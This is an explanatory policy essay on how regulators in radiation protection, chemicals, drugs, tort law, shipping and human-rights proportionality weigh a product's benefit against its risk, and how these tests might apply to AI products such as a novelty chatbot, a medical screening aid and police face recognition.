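Radiation protection exempts some very small risks, but only if the activity has some benefit. Regulators commonly exempt artificial sources that give a person no more than about 10 microsieverts a year, which carries a yearly risk of fatal cancer of about 1 in 2 million on the usual estimate of 5% per sievert. The International Commission on Radiological Protection's *Scope of Radiological Protection Control Measures* (2007) recommends three further conditions for exemption: protection must already be as good as is reasonable, accidents that would undermine it must be unlikely, and the activity itself must be justified.

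For AI, an exemption that ignored worth would cover both the chatbot and the screening aid once their risks were low. One modelled on the ICRP's would first require each to do more good than harm. If the yearly risk of death were 1 in a million and each death were valued at $5 million, a product would need to provide at least $5 of benefit per exposed person per year. Many products that people choose to keep using would pass. Those that failed would be products that users barely value or that endanger many people who get nothing from them.

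The drawback is that someone must judge the benefit, which takes some of the time the exemption was meant to save. A regulator could judge it once for each class of use, much as the minimal-risk tier of the EU's AI Act depends on the type of use. But a class can be too broad. Colour additives were valued mainly for "eye appeal", yet drug manufacturers told Congress in 1960 that colours also helped prevent mistakes by letting patients tell their medicines apart.

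### Harms without a known rate

An exemption level can't be applied without an estimate of the risk, and several AI harms have no known rate. For example, we don't know how often chatbots contribute to suicides. At the American suicide rate of about 14 per 100,000 a year, about 42,000 people in a population of 300 million would die by suicide anyway. Another 300 deaths would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between years. Investigators can examine individual cases, but a collection of cases does not show how common such deaths are.

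Emotional dependence on companion chatbots is even harder to measure, because researchers would first have to agree on when attachment becomes harm. The chatbots' effects on children's development may take decades to appear. Researchers also have no series of past catastrophes from which to calculate how often an AI model will help someone build a biological weapon or escape human control. By contrast, a hospital can count a screening aid's mistakes by comparing its results with later diagnoses, so the more valuable product may be the one whose risk is easier to measure.

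An unmeasured risk should not be called de minimis, because it might not be small. Congress faced a similar problem in 1960, when the health secretary, Arthur Flemming, testified that nobody knew how to set a safe dose of a carcinogen. He argued that people could not avoid every carcinogen, so there was no reason to add unnecessary ones. His argument is strongest for trivial uses, because people lose little by giving them up, but it would be a poor reason to withhold a screening aid that saves many lives.

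Flemming also promised to ask Congress for more discretion once science provided a basis for it. In 1996 Congress set a numerical limit for pesticide residues. It repealed a ban on some cancer-causing residues in processed food and added a stricter standard for both raw and processed food, a cancer risk of no more than 1 in a million (Turner 2011). But it left the rule for colours in place. In January 2025 FDA revoked its approval of Red No. 3 in food and medicines taken by mouth because the dye causes cancer in male rats. The mechanism that causes cancer in the rats does not occur in humans, and FDA (2025) stated that the available evidence did not support claims that the dye endangers people.

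## Which fields already ask whether a hazardous product is worth having?

Congress barred cancer-causing colours partly because it saw little use in them, but it had no procedure for judging usefulness. Radiation protection has such a procedure, which requires the promoter of a new radioactive product to show that it is worth having as well as safe. The European Commission has proposed a similar entry test for the most harmful chemicals. Drug regulators, research ethics committees, courts and shipping regulators generally accept more risk from an activity that does more good, but they seldom refuse a whole category of product for being trivial.

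### Radiation protection begins with the use

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) bases radiation protection on three principles. Justification means any decision that changes people's exposure should do more good than harm. Optimisation means keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA). Dose limits cap the total dose one person receives from regulated sources, excluding medical exposure as a patient.

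ICRP Publication 103, the commission's 2007 general recommendations, applies the principles in a fixed order. A use must pass the justification test before optimisation and the dose limits apply, so a promoter can't make up for a lack of benefit by keeping doses low. ALARP allowed the maker of product A, the novelty chatbot, to comply fully while A did more harm than good, but the justification principle would require A to do more good than harm before it could go on sale.

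Nobody can estimate a product's total harm without assuming some level of protection, so the order is not strict. In practice, an applicant has to describe the safeguards when arguing that the product is worth having.

The ICRP asks only that the benefits outweigh the harms and does not expect radiation authorities to search for the best alternative. The benefits also don't have to go to the people exposed. A few people could therefore receive large doses for the benefit of others, so the ICRP also restricts the dose that any one person may receive from a particular source.

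The United States may soon drop the optimisation step. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed in 2026 to abolish ALARA and keep the dose limits. The NRC's chairman says this removes ambiguity without lowering the standard. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, warns that people living near nuclear facilities could receive higher doses. If operators no longer have to push doses below the limits, the initial decision to allow a use will matter more.

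### Toys, brooches and cosmetics

Some uses fail the justification test without any calculation. The IAEA's *Justification of Practices, Including Non-Medical Human Imaging* (2014) lists the deliberate addition of radioactive substances to food, drink and cosmetics, frivolous uses in products such as toys and jewellery, and X-raying people for art or publicity. One of its examples is a brooch coloured with uranium. The brooch would not qualify for an exemption even if its dose were tiny, because only justified practices can be exempted.

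UK Government's *The Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004* (2019) explains similar bans in British law. Nobody may deliberately add radioactive substances to toys or personal ornaments, or import or export such goods or radioactive cosmetics. A toy is anything designed or intended for children under 14 to play with, even if it has other uses. The ban covers ornaments whose radioactivity is purely decorative. Watches lit by tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, are different because the light helps the wearer tell the time, and they are on Britain's list of existing practices.

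The NRC still accepts several long-standing uses, including uranium as a colouring for certain decorative glass. Many jewellers sell gemstones irradiated to improve their colour, which can leave the stones slightly radioactive for a while. That example comes from a draft IAEA guide circulated with NRC's *Opportunity to Review and Comment on International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Draft* (2013). According to the draft, some countries prohibit very common products that others consider justified. One of its case studies concerns a decision that selling a type of smoke detector to the public was no longer justified.

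### Who decides whether a use is justified?

In Britain, ministers rather than safety inspectors make this decision. Anyone who wants to introduce a new class of practice must submit an appraisal of its benefits and harms, including economic, social and environmental ones, and estimate how widely people will use it. The applicant does not have to compare the practice with alternatives. The minister must consult nine public bodies, including the Health and Safety Executive, and can hold a public inquiry. A minister with a role in promoting the technology must leave the decision to a colleague.

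The government publishes its reasons. Anyone may later ask for a review if important new evidence emerges about the practice or another way of achieving the same purpose. But practices already under way in Britain before 6 February 2018 count as existing and generally need no application.

According to the British guidance, comparing benefits with harms will usually be subjective. The IAEA is concerned that a radiation regulator's staff may apply their personal tastes, because the regulator knows how to assess doses but has no special skill in judging benefits. It recommends an advisory panel that could include consumer groups, manufacturers, academics and officials. Where possible, the panel should agree on its criteria before it considers a particular use.

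An ICRP task group is still working out how to value benefits, how to balance individual rights against the common good and who should make the final decision, according to ICRP's *Application of the Principle of Justification*. Mayall (2023), in *Application of the principle of Justification*, adds the ethical question of what makes a use "just".

### A higher dose for a more useful product

Under the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Consumer Product Policy Statement* (2014), approval depends on both a product's radiation and its apparent usefulness. The NRC assumes that any product is useful to some degree and normally investigates no further. But if the benefit is doubtful and the product might become common in people's homes, its usefulness may decide whether it is approved. The NRC suggests, as it did in an earlier version of the policy, that toys, novelties and adornments may have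 only marginal benefit.

The NRC also lets more useful products give larger doses. For self-luminous products, which can serve many purposes, the main dose criterion for routine use is 1 millirem a year. For gas and smoke detectors, which must protect health, safety or property, it is 5 millirem. The yearly risks of fatal cancer from these doses are about 1 in 2 million and 1 in 400,000, respectively. Both doses are well below the general public limit of 100 millirem.

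This is a working example of a risk threshold that depends on the class of use. The NRC considered the benefit when it wrote the criteria, so its staff can apply them without reassessing the benefit of every smoke detector. The difference between classes is modest, however. The dose limit for a detector is five times that for a self-luminous product, whereas under the net-benefit test in the first section, screening aid B could be 25 times as dangerous as chatbot A.

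The NRC can also reject a self-luminous product because it can't foresee how people will use it. CampCo wanted to sell small glowing tritium markers without its customers needing a licence. It argued that the doses were within the limits and that the markers would help campers find their tents and emergency workers find equipment in the dark. The NRC refused in *Commercial Distribution of Tritium Markers* (2015) because people might wear the markers as jewellery or hang them on zips, children would like them, and battery-powered lights could do much the same job.

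The NRC's exemption for self-luminous products excludes toys, adornments and products with mainly frivolous purposes. CampCo had complained that nobody had clearly defined "frivolous use". The NRC replied that its staff could use the dictionary meanings of words such as "toy" and "adornment". This is a weak reply to a company deciding whether to develop a product, although a precise definition would probably be easy to design around.

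The policy also covers the combined dose from many products, even if each is harmless enough alone. The NRC relies on distributors' reports to estimate this total. In May 2026 it proposed a broad revision of its rules on radioactive materials (NRC, 2026). According to *Material Changes* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, distributors would no longer have to report annually on exempt consumer products, only keep records and produce them on request. The NRC had found the reports inconsistent and seldom used them. Without them, though, it may be slower to notice a rise in the combined dose.

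### Essential uses of harmful chemicals

A product can pass the justification test by giving people enough pleasure, but pleasure alone would not meet the test in the European Commission's *Guiding criteria and principles for the essential use concept in EU legislation* (2024). The Commission would call a use of a "most harmful" substance, such as a known carcinogen, essential only if there is no acceptable alternative and the use is necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society.

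If A's users valued it at $200 million a year instead of $20 million, it would do four times as much good as harm and easily pass a net-benefit test. It would still fail the Commission's first condition, because the list of critical functions includes scientific research and the protection of cultural heritage but not amusement. B would meet that condition but could fail the second if a safer screening method worked well enough. The IAEA, by contrast, advises regulators not to reject a radioactive product merely because an alternative exists.

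The Commission judges each use of a substance in its setting, not the product itself. A chemical may be essential in a surgical lamp but not in a household lamp, or in an aircraft engine but not in the decoration on the aircraft's seats. The Commission disregards whether a particular consumer or company considers the use essential. Approval would normally be temporary and come with conditions to reduce exposure, especially for children and pregnant women.

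The idea comes from the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, whose members adopted an essential-use test in 1992. Asthma inhalers, for example, kept using these chemicals as propellants for years after hairsprays had stopped. The Commission's version has no legal force until legislators write it into a particular law, and when the Commission published it, no EU law defined an essential use. It is also for substances that the EU already wants to phase out. If it were applied to consumer goods in general, it would forbid most of what people buy for pleasure.

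### Medicine, research, courts and shipping

Medicine, research, tort law and shipping use expected benefit mainly to decide how much risk is acceptable, but they have very different judges.

| Field | Who judges worth | On what evidence | What happens to trivial uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and devices | The regulator | Clinical trials and later safety reports | They must be nearly free of serious risk |
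| Research on people | An ethics committee | The study plan and earlier findings | The committee refuses them if the risk is not worth the knowledge |
| Tort law | A judge or jury, usually after an injury | Whatever the two sides present | They stay lawful, but the defendant is more likely to pay |
| Shipping | In effect, the market | Revenue and accident records | They get the same allowance per dollar as any other use |

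No effective drug is harmless, so the FDA treats a drug as safe if its benefits outweigh its risks for the use on the label. Doxorubicin can permanently damage the heart, yet it has been a standard cancer drug for decades because the cancers it treats are often deadly. The FDA would not approve a wrinkle treatment with the same risk.

A drug's benefits can also justify its risks for one use but not for another. Thalidomide, which doctors once gave to pregnant women for morning sickness, caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies. The FDA approved it in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy and in 2006 for a blood cancer, with strict measures to prevent pregnancy. Limiting who gets a drug can also change whether its benefits outweigh its risks. Alosetron, a treatment for irritable bowel syndrome, left the American market in 2000 after reports of serious bowel damage and deaths.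 Patients campaigned for its return, and in 2002 the FDA allowed it back for women with severe symptoms.

European device law has a separate standard for certain products with no medical purpose, such as coloured contact lenses and cosmetic fillers. A medical device may carry risks that its benefit to the patient outweighs, but these products must carry either no risk or no more than the maximum acceptable risk consistent with a high level of protection. Their makers can't justify a serious danger by how much customers like the result.

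In research ethics, who benefits matters more. Under the Nuremberg Code of 1947, the risk of an experiment should never exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem, and experiments must not be "random and unnecessary". American ethics committees now weigh the risk against both the benefit to participants and the importance of the knowledge sought.

The American rules are tighter for children. If a child may benefit directly, a committee can approve a substantial risk, as long as the benefit justifies it and the balance of risk and benefit is at least as good as that of the available alternatives. If the child gains nothing, the risk should normally be minimal, about what a child meets in daily life or at a routine check-up. The committee can allow a minor increase over that for research likely to yield vital knowledge about the child's own condition. Anything riskier has to go to the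 health secretary, who must consult experts and the public. A large benefit to other people therefore does little to raise the risk a committee can approve for a child. If product B put children at serious risk to save older patients, saving 100 lives a year would not be enough for the committee to approve it.

Courts usually consider an activity's worth only after somebody has been hurt. In *Watt v Hertfordshire County Council* (1954), firefighters rushing to free a trapped woman carried a heavy jack on an unsuitable lorry, and the jack slipped and injured one of them. The Court of Appeal found no negligence. Lord Justice Denning said the injured firefighter would have won if the journey had been an ordinary commercial one, because saving life, unlike making a profit, justifies considerable risk.

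English courts also weigh the value of recreation. In *Tomlinson v Congleton* (2003), the House of Lords decided that a council did not have to close a lakeside beach to protect people who ignored its signs and dived into shallow water, partly because many others enjoyed the beach safely. The Compensation Act 2006 lets judges consider whether demanding a precaution would discourage a "desirable activity", which it does not define. But in 2010, after a 13-year-old scout hurt himself in a game played in the dark, a majority of the Court of Appeal held that the extra excitement did not justify the extra danger.

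The United States also has strict liability, under which the operator of an abnormally dangerous activity pays for the harm it causes even if it took all reasonable care. Section 520 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, lists six factors for identifying such an activity. One is whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community, so a cement works might escape strict liability in a town whose economy depends on cement. The later *Restatement (Third)* dropped this factor, and there is a good case for doing so, since an activity that does so much good should be able to pay the people it injures.

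Strict liability can work as an entry test without anyone having to judge what a product is worth. If A had to pay $50 million a year for its ten deaths, it would probably close, because its users value it at only $20 million. B could pay the same amount, because its benefit is worth $500 million. But this works only if victims can prove what harmed them, and a family would often struggle to prove that a chatbot caused a suicide.

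Shipping has the most explicit formula. In 2000 Norway proposed to the International Maritime Organization that a ship's acceptable societal risk should rise with its economic value. Rolf Skjong and Magnus Eknes set out the reasoning in *Economic activity and societal risk acceptance* (2001). If *E* is the ship's yearly economic value and *r* is the number of deaths per dollar in comparable industries, the average acceptable number of deaths a year is

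*r* × *E*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *r* is one death per $1 billion and that a ship with a crew of 20 earns $20 million a year. The acceptable average is then 0.02 deaths a year. To spread this over small and large accidents, the method makes an accident that kills at least *N* people *N* times rarer than one that kills at least one. If *F* is the yearly frequency of any fatal accident, expected deaths are

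*F* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/20) ≈ 3.6 × *F*,

so *F* is about 0.0056, or one fatal accident in 180 years. Risks more than ten times higher are intolerable, risks more than ten times lower are negligible, and ALARP applies in between.

At the same ratio, A could cause up to 0.2 deaths a year and B up to 5 before becoming intolerable. Each causes ten, so both fail, even though B saves 100 people. The formula converts the patients B saves into dollars, then applies a limit based on the accident record of industries that mostly produce money. It also doesn't account for what the money is for, so a luxury cruise ship is allowed more risk than a ferry that earns less.

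### How far the comparison with AI holds

Radiation regulators can compare products by dose, since a millirem from a watch counts the same as a millirem from a smoke detector. This lets the NRC allow one class of product five times the dose of another. AI harms such as a false cancer alarm, a child's attachment to a talking toy and help with making a weapon have no common unit. But regulators don't always need one to decide whether to allow a product at all. The European Commission's chemical criteria start from a substance's hazardous properties, and the bans on radioactive toys require no dose estimate. A legislature could likewise refuse certain uses of AI without first estimating how many people they would harm.

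Banning language models in toys would need a stronger case than banning radioactive material in ornaments, because it would remove more of the product's value. A jeweller can colour a brooch with something other than uranium, and the wearer loses almost nothing. In a talking toy, the language model supplies the conversation that the buyer is paying for.

General-purpose models are more like CampCo's markers. A regulator that refused every model whose uses it could not foresee would block both the novelties and the screening aids that developers might build on those models. A better approach, drawn from chemical and drug regulation, is to treat the model as the substance and judge each application separately. Britain's radiation rules allow a single decision to cover a class of uses with broadly similar benefits and harms, and ministers can attach conditions to keep the class within those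 bounds.

It is hard to limit a product to its approved use, however. After the FDA approved thalidomide for leprosy patients, doctors prescribed it mostly for cancer. A doctor had to sign each of those prescriptions, but a teenager can ask a novelty chatbot for medical advice without anyone's approval. A developer can also change an AI product's behaviour overnight with an update, while a British review of a radioactive product can begin only when there is important new evidence.

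Some risks are not specific to one application. If thieves copied a powerful model and used it to attack hospitals, it would make little sense to attribute the harm to the toy or the screening aid that ran on the same model. Radiation protection has a similar problem with nuclear waste, and British guidance solves it by counting waste as part of the practice that produces it. The guidance sometimes treats the transport of radioactive material as a practice in its own right, when transport is the only part of the activity that takes place in Britain. An AI regulator would have to choose between these approaches, either dividing a model's shared risks among its applications or requiring the developer to justify the model itself.

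## What does the legal test of proportionality require of an AI system?

Radiation and chemicals regulators judge whether a product's benefits justify its harm. Courts similarly require a state that interferes with a right such as privacy to show that its aim justifies the interference. Judges have applied this proportionality test to police use of AI, and UNESCO has extended the idea to AI in general.

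"Proportionate" also has a weaker meaning in AI policy, where lawmakers often call a rule proportionate if it is no stricter than the risk warrants. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) describes the EU's law in this sense, as regulating AI systems "according to the risks they pose". A harmless chatbot then gets light rules whether or not it is useful. Under the human rights test, by contrast, an interference with someone's rights must be no greater than its aim warrants, so a judge has to consider how much the aim matters.

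### The four steps

Live face recognition software compares the faces of passers-by with stored images. Police could use it to search a railway station for an abducted child, and a shop could use it to recognise returning customers and show them advertisements based on their past purchases.

The test first requires a legitimate aim. In the version British courts follow, from *Bank Mellat* (2013), a case about sanctions on an Iranian bank, the aim must be important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right. Finding the child obviously qualifies. Selling more shoes is lawful, but a judge could reasonably find that it isn't important enough and end the analysis there.

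The second step, suitability, requires that the measure help to achieve the aim. This is usually easy to show, but not always. South Wales Police ordinarily kept under-18s off their watchlists because the software was less accurate with young faces, though they made exceptions for children at significant risk of harm.

Next, the measure must be necessary. It fails this test if a less intrusive measure could be used without unacceptably compromising the aim. The shop could offer a loyalty card to customers who want personalised advertisements, so it doesn't need to scan everyone. The police could give officers the child's photograph, but officers may miss a face in a crowd, and the delay could be fatal.

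If the measure passes the first three steps, the court asks whether it strikes a fair balance between the individual's rights and the community's interests. The worth of a use matters most at this fourth step, where a use can fail because it achieves too little. Even a very valuable use can still fail at an earlier step.

The test binds the police directly. Shops face similar requirements mainly through data protection law, which in the EU generally forbids them from using facial recognition to identify customers without explicit consent.

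### Alexy's weight formula

The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy tried to make the last step more exact. He grades the interference with a right as light, moderate or serious, and the importance of the aim on the same scale. In his example of tobacco regulation, compulsory health warnings interfere lightly with manufacturers' freedom to trade, a ban on vending machines moderately, and a total ban on tobacco seriously.

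The three grades count as 1, 2 and 4. With subscript 1 for the right and subscript 2 for the aim, the right's relative weight is

(*I*₁ × *A*₁ × *R*₁) ÷ (*I*₂ × *A*₂ × *R*₂).

*I* is the grade just described. *A* is the abstract weight of the right or aim, before anyone looks at the case. *R* is the reliability of the evidence, which counts as 1 if it is certain, ½ if it is plausible and ¼ if it is merely not evidently false. The interference is disproportionate if the result is above 1 and justified if it is below 1. If the result is exactly 1, the two sides tie and Alexy leaves the choice to the legislature.

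Suppose that being scanned is a moderate interference, that the scanning is certain to happen, and that the abstract weights are equal and so cancel out.

| Use of face recognition | Interference | Importance of the aim | Reliability of the expected benefit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abducted child, seen entering the station | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.5: justified |
| Abducted child, who may plausibly be there | 2 | 4 | ½ | 1: tie |
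| Abducted child, with no particular reason to look there | 2 | 4 | ¼ | 2: disproportionate |
| Personalised advertising | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2: disproportionate |

Searching for the child without a lead gets the same score as advertising to shoppers, because a worthy purpose is not enough without good reason to think the system will serve it.

The shop's result in the table is probably too low. Police looking for one child can delete every other face immediately, but a shop that wants to recognise returning customers has to keep a record of them. If that makes the interference serious, the shop's result rises to 4.

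### What the court decided in Bridges

In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), the Court of Appeal considered South Wales Police's trial of live face recognition. The force used the system about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019, mostly at large public events, and may have scanned 500,000 faces. The software compared each face with a watchlist, typically of 400 to 800 people. If it found a possible match, an officer compared the two images before anyone approached the person. The software deleted unmatched faces immediately.

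Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said that the cameras had captured his image twice in Cardiff, on a shopping street in December 2017 and at a defence exhibition three months later. On the shopping street, police searched for 919 people, including almost everyone suspected of a crime in the force's area. The system produced ten possible matches, two of them wrong, and police made two arrests. At the exhibition, it correctly identified a woman who had made a false bomb report about the previous year's event, and police took no further action.

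Bridges's lawyers disputed only the fourth step, the fair balance. They argued that the lower court should have counted the effect on everyone scanned, not just on him. The Court of Appeal disagreed, saying that the effect on Bridges was negligible and did not become weightier because other people experienced it too. The judges said that balancing was "not a question of simple multiplication". They suggested that the effect on everyone might count in a challenge to a general policy, but Bridges had complained about what happened to him.

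This is hard to reconcile with the reasoning about small risks in earlier sections, where a harm too small to worry one person became serious across 300 million. It also weighs the whole community's benefit against only one man's privacy, which makes the comparison lopsided. But the judges had a point, because half a million people each losing a moment's privacy is not obviously as bad as the police wrongly arresting one person.

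The judges had already found the scanning unlawful because the police's policies left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, so the ruling on proportionality did not decide the case. An interference without a proper legal basis is unlawful, however useful or proportionate it is. The force's data protection assessment was also inadequate because it had not dealt with these defects.

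The judges also held that the police had breached their equality duty by not doing enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. They did not find that the software was biased. An officer had reviewed 290 alerts, 208 of them false, and seen no bias. But he couldn't compare error rates between groups, because he didn't know the race or sex of the many people who had passed the cameras without an alert. Their data had been deleted automatically to protect their privacy.

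### Later cases have left necessity open

In the High Court of Justice's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), two judges upheld the London police's newer policy, which has detailed rules on who may be on a watchlist and where cameras may go. Thompson's experience was much worse than Bridges's, because the system mistook him for his brother and officers threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. Averaging the interference over everyone scanned would hide how serious it was for him.

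The claimants did not challenge the policy's proportionality. The legal scholar William Page points out in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (2026) that the court therefore never considered whether the police needed face recognition or whether any particular use was proportionate in practice. Thompson intends to appeal.

In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the government promised a law under which police could use the technology only when they believe wanted people could be in the area. It reported that fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, had led to 173 arrests in about six months and that crime there was 10.5% lower than a year earlier. The arrests are good evidence of suitability but weaker evidence of necessity, since officers might have found some of those people without the cameras. The comparison with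 the previous year can't show how much of the fall in crime was due to the cameras.

The government also plans a new oversight body, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). But the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner asks what the measures of necessity and proportionality will look like in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026).

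### The EU's exceptions for police

The EU's AI Act puts much of this balancing into legislation. Article 5 bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, which includes live face recognition, unless it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
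- finding a suspect in a listed serious crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even then, police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. They must consider the seriousness, likelihood and scale both of the harm if they do not use it and of the consequences for the rights of everyone concerned if they do. The law therefore treats the system's benefit as avoided harm, described in the same terms as a risk. Because they must consider scale on both sides, EU police could not dismiss the effect on a crowd as easily as the judges did in *Bridges*.

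The police must assess the impact on fundamental rights beforehand and get permission from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without permission, but they must apply for it within 24 hours, and if they are refused they must stop and delete the results. Each use must also have limits on its duration, location and the people sought.

The search for the abducted child could meet these conditions if police had a reason to look in that station. The deployment on the Cardiff shopping street would have been very unlikely to meet them, because the watchlist included people suspected of any crime at all.

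Police in a member state can use the exceptions only after the state passes its own law, which may set stricter rules. Italy has started using real-time face recognition, while the EU's rights agency monitors concerns about privacy and surveillance (McConvey, 2026, *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk*).

### From police powers to any use of AI

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, applies proportionality much more widely. Its non-binding *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) includes a principle called "Proportionality and Do No Harm", which says that no step in developing or using an AI system should go beyond what is necessary for a legitimate aim. Anyone who chooses to use AI should be able to justify that choice and the method, which should suit its context, rest on rigorous science and respect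 human rights. UNESCO also rules out social scoring and mass surveillance, and makes no provision for weighing their benefits.

In *Proportionality principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, Karliuk (2023) develops a similar idea but says it is not an interpretation of UNESCO's text. Karliuk proposes tests of suitability, necessity and desirability, partly to settle conflicts between ethical principles and partly because the dominant AI methods harm the environment. For example, a developer might have to explain why a task needs a huge model rather than a small one. Karliuk says the tests could also determine whether to use AI for a purpose at all. An application would then have to pass them before going ahead, as with the justification principle in radiation protection, but the applicant would also have to consider alternatives. As under ALARP, whether a novelty chatbot counted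 as "necessary" would depend on how its maker described its aim.

### Where cost-benefit analysis gives a different answer

Suppose a camera search for the child costs $10,000, a search by officers with photographs costs $50,000, and both are equally likely to succeed. If 20,000 passers-by each value not being scanned at $1, the cameras cost society $30,000 in all, and a cost-benefit analyst would choose them. A court applying the necessity step would tend to favour the officers, because they achieve the same aim with less intrusion. The extra $40,000 would matter only if it placed an unreasonable burden on the police.

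The two methods also differ on rights that may never be traded for other benefits. Proportionality applies to what ForHumanity's *BOK Proportionality Study* (2025) calls qualified rights, such as privacy and free expression, which a state may limit for important public interests. The ban on torture is absolute, so if an AI system helped interrogators torture prisoners, a court would not weigh the lives that the prisoners' answers might save. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state may not kill innocent passengers to save people on the ground.

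That ruling doesn't necessarily rule out product B, the screening aid that kills ten people a year and saves 100, because nobody chooses B's victims or uses their deaths to save the others. But if we extend Alexy's formula to private products, B comes out as a tie. Death is serious on both sides, so the result is 4 ÷ 4 = 1, even though B saves 90 more people than it kills. The formula works better for product A, the novelty chatbot. Weighing ten deaths, a serious harm, against amusement, a light benefit, gives 4 ÷ 1 = 4, and nobody has to put a price on either. The three-point scale is useful for comparing different kinds of good and harm, but it is too crude when there are lives on both sides.

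### Do the numbers hide a value judgement?

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that judges have no rational standard for weighing rights against public aims, so they do it arbitrarily or by habit. A formula could make this worse by making a judge's moral opinion look like a calculation. With product A, for example, someone who graded the ten deaths would call the harm serious, but someone who graded each user's 1 in 100,000 risk might call it light, and A would then tie at 1 ÷ 1. Both would do the arithmetic correctly, but they would disagree about what to grade.

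Alexy replies that each number stands for a claim that someone has to defend with reasons. A judge who calls an interference "light" has to explain why, and a critic can dispute that step alone. This is a fair reply, and in this respect the method is better than simply announcing that a measure is reasonable. In *Bridges*, for example, readers can see that the result depended on treating each scan as negligible and refusing to add them up.

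But a judgement is reviewed only if somebody asks for it to be. Bridges's lawyers made no argument on appeal about less intrusive means, and the London claimants did not raise proportionality at all. A company that applied the test to its own product would face even less challenge, unless it had to publish its grades and its reasons for them.

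## Do people accept more risk for more benefit, and should they?

The tests described so far leave ministers, regulators and judges to weigh risk against benefit. In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr looked at the risks that people already ran to try to find out how the public weighs them. He inferred that people accept far more risk from an activity that benefits them more. Later researchers rejected his arithmetic but found some support for the pattern when they asked people directly. But a trade-off that people accept can still be unfair, especially to someone who bears the risk and gets none of the benefit.

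### Starr's inference from accident records

Starr assumed that society had reached a roughly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of familiar activities through trial and error. If so, accident records would show what people find acceptable, and the same balance could guide decisions about new technologies. This method is called "revealed preference".

He measured risk in deaths per hour of exposure and benefit in dollars per person per year. For a voluntary activity such as skiing, the benefit was what the average participant spent on it. For an involuntary one such as electricity supply, it was what the activity added to the average income. He drew three main conclusions:

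- Accepted risk rises with roughly the third power of the benefit, so an activity worth twice as much may be eight times as dangerous.
- People accept about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones with the same benefit.
- The risk of dying from disease seems to be a psychological yardstick for other risks.

Otway and Cohen (1975) reworked Starr's data in *Revealed Preferences* and got different results. Part of Starr's evidence that accepted risk rises with the third power of benefit was that miners' accident rates rose steeply with their wages. But safe jobs also pay a wage, so only part of a miner's pay can be compensation for danger. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour for ordinary work, risk rose roughly in proportion to the remaining pay. Large mines also tended to pay better than small ones and have fewer accidents.

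For voluntary activities in general, the best fit was a power of 1.8. Starr had only four data points for involuntary activities, and he had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily because natural hazards have no benefit. The other three gave roughly a sixth power. The new lines for voluntary and involuntary risk crossed, so the ratio between them was not constant, and Otway and Cohen considered any figure such as 1,000 speculative.

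The benefit estimates were also unreliable. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year by estimating how much the American economy would shrink without it. Otway and Cohen showed that an estimate based on the electricity industry's own output would be no more than about $100.

These differences greatly affect any limits based on the curves. Product A, the novelty chatbot, breaks even at four deaths a year. Product B, the screening aid, is worth 25 times as much, so the curves would allow it 4 × 25^p deaths a year, where p is the chosen power.

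| Relationship between risk and benefit | Power | Deaths a year allowed for B |
|---|---|---|
| Net-benefit test | 1 | 100 |
| Otway and Cohen, voluntary activities | 1.8 | About 1,300 |
| Starr | 3 | 62,500 |
| Otway and Cohen, involuntary activities | About 6 | More than the 1 million people exposed |

B saves only 100 people a year. If permitted harm rises with the benefit raised to any power above 1, it grows faster than the benefit, so a valuable enough activity could be allowed to do more harm than good. Part of Otway and Cohen's complaint was that other people quoted Starr's curves as if they were laws of behaviour, without the caveats he had attached.

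Accident records also can't show what people believed when they took a risk, or what alternatives they had. A miner may take a dangerous job because he underestimates the danger or because his town has no other work. In either case, his choice is weak evidence that he finds the risk acceptable.

### What people say they would accept

In 1978 Fischhoff and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, and how much risk from each would be acceptable. The participants saw little systematic relationship between existing risks and benefits, and they generally thought that existing risks were too high. This counts against Starr's assumption that society had already found a good balance between the two. But the risks they would accept did rise with the benefit, as Starr had claimed.

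The participants also rated the risks on nine characteristics, such as whether people run them voluntarily. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that voluntariness is only one of several influences on how much risk people will accept for a given benefit. The others include familiarity, control, fairness, scientific knowledge and the potential for catastrophe. The original participants were a small and unusually civic-minded group, but later surveys broadly supported the link between benefit and acceptable risk.

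Many people do not judge risk and benefit separately. Slovic and colleagues describe a study that sorted people by how they saw a set of hazards. Some saw certain activities as both very risky and very beneficial, while others, whom the researchers called "polarized", saw beneficial activities as safe and dangerous ones as useless. In 1994 Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic linked this pattern to people's general attitudes: someone who likes a technology tends to judge its risk low and its benefit high.

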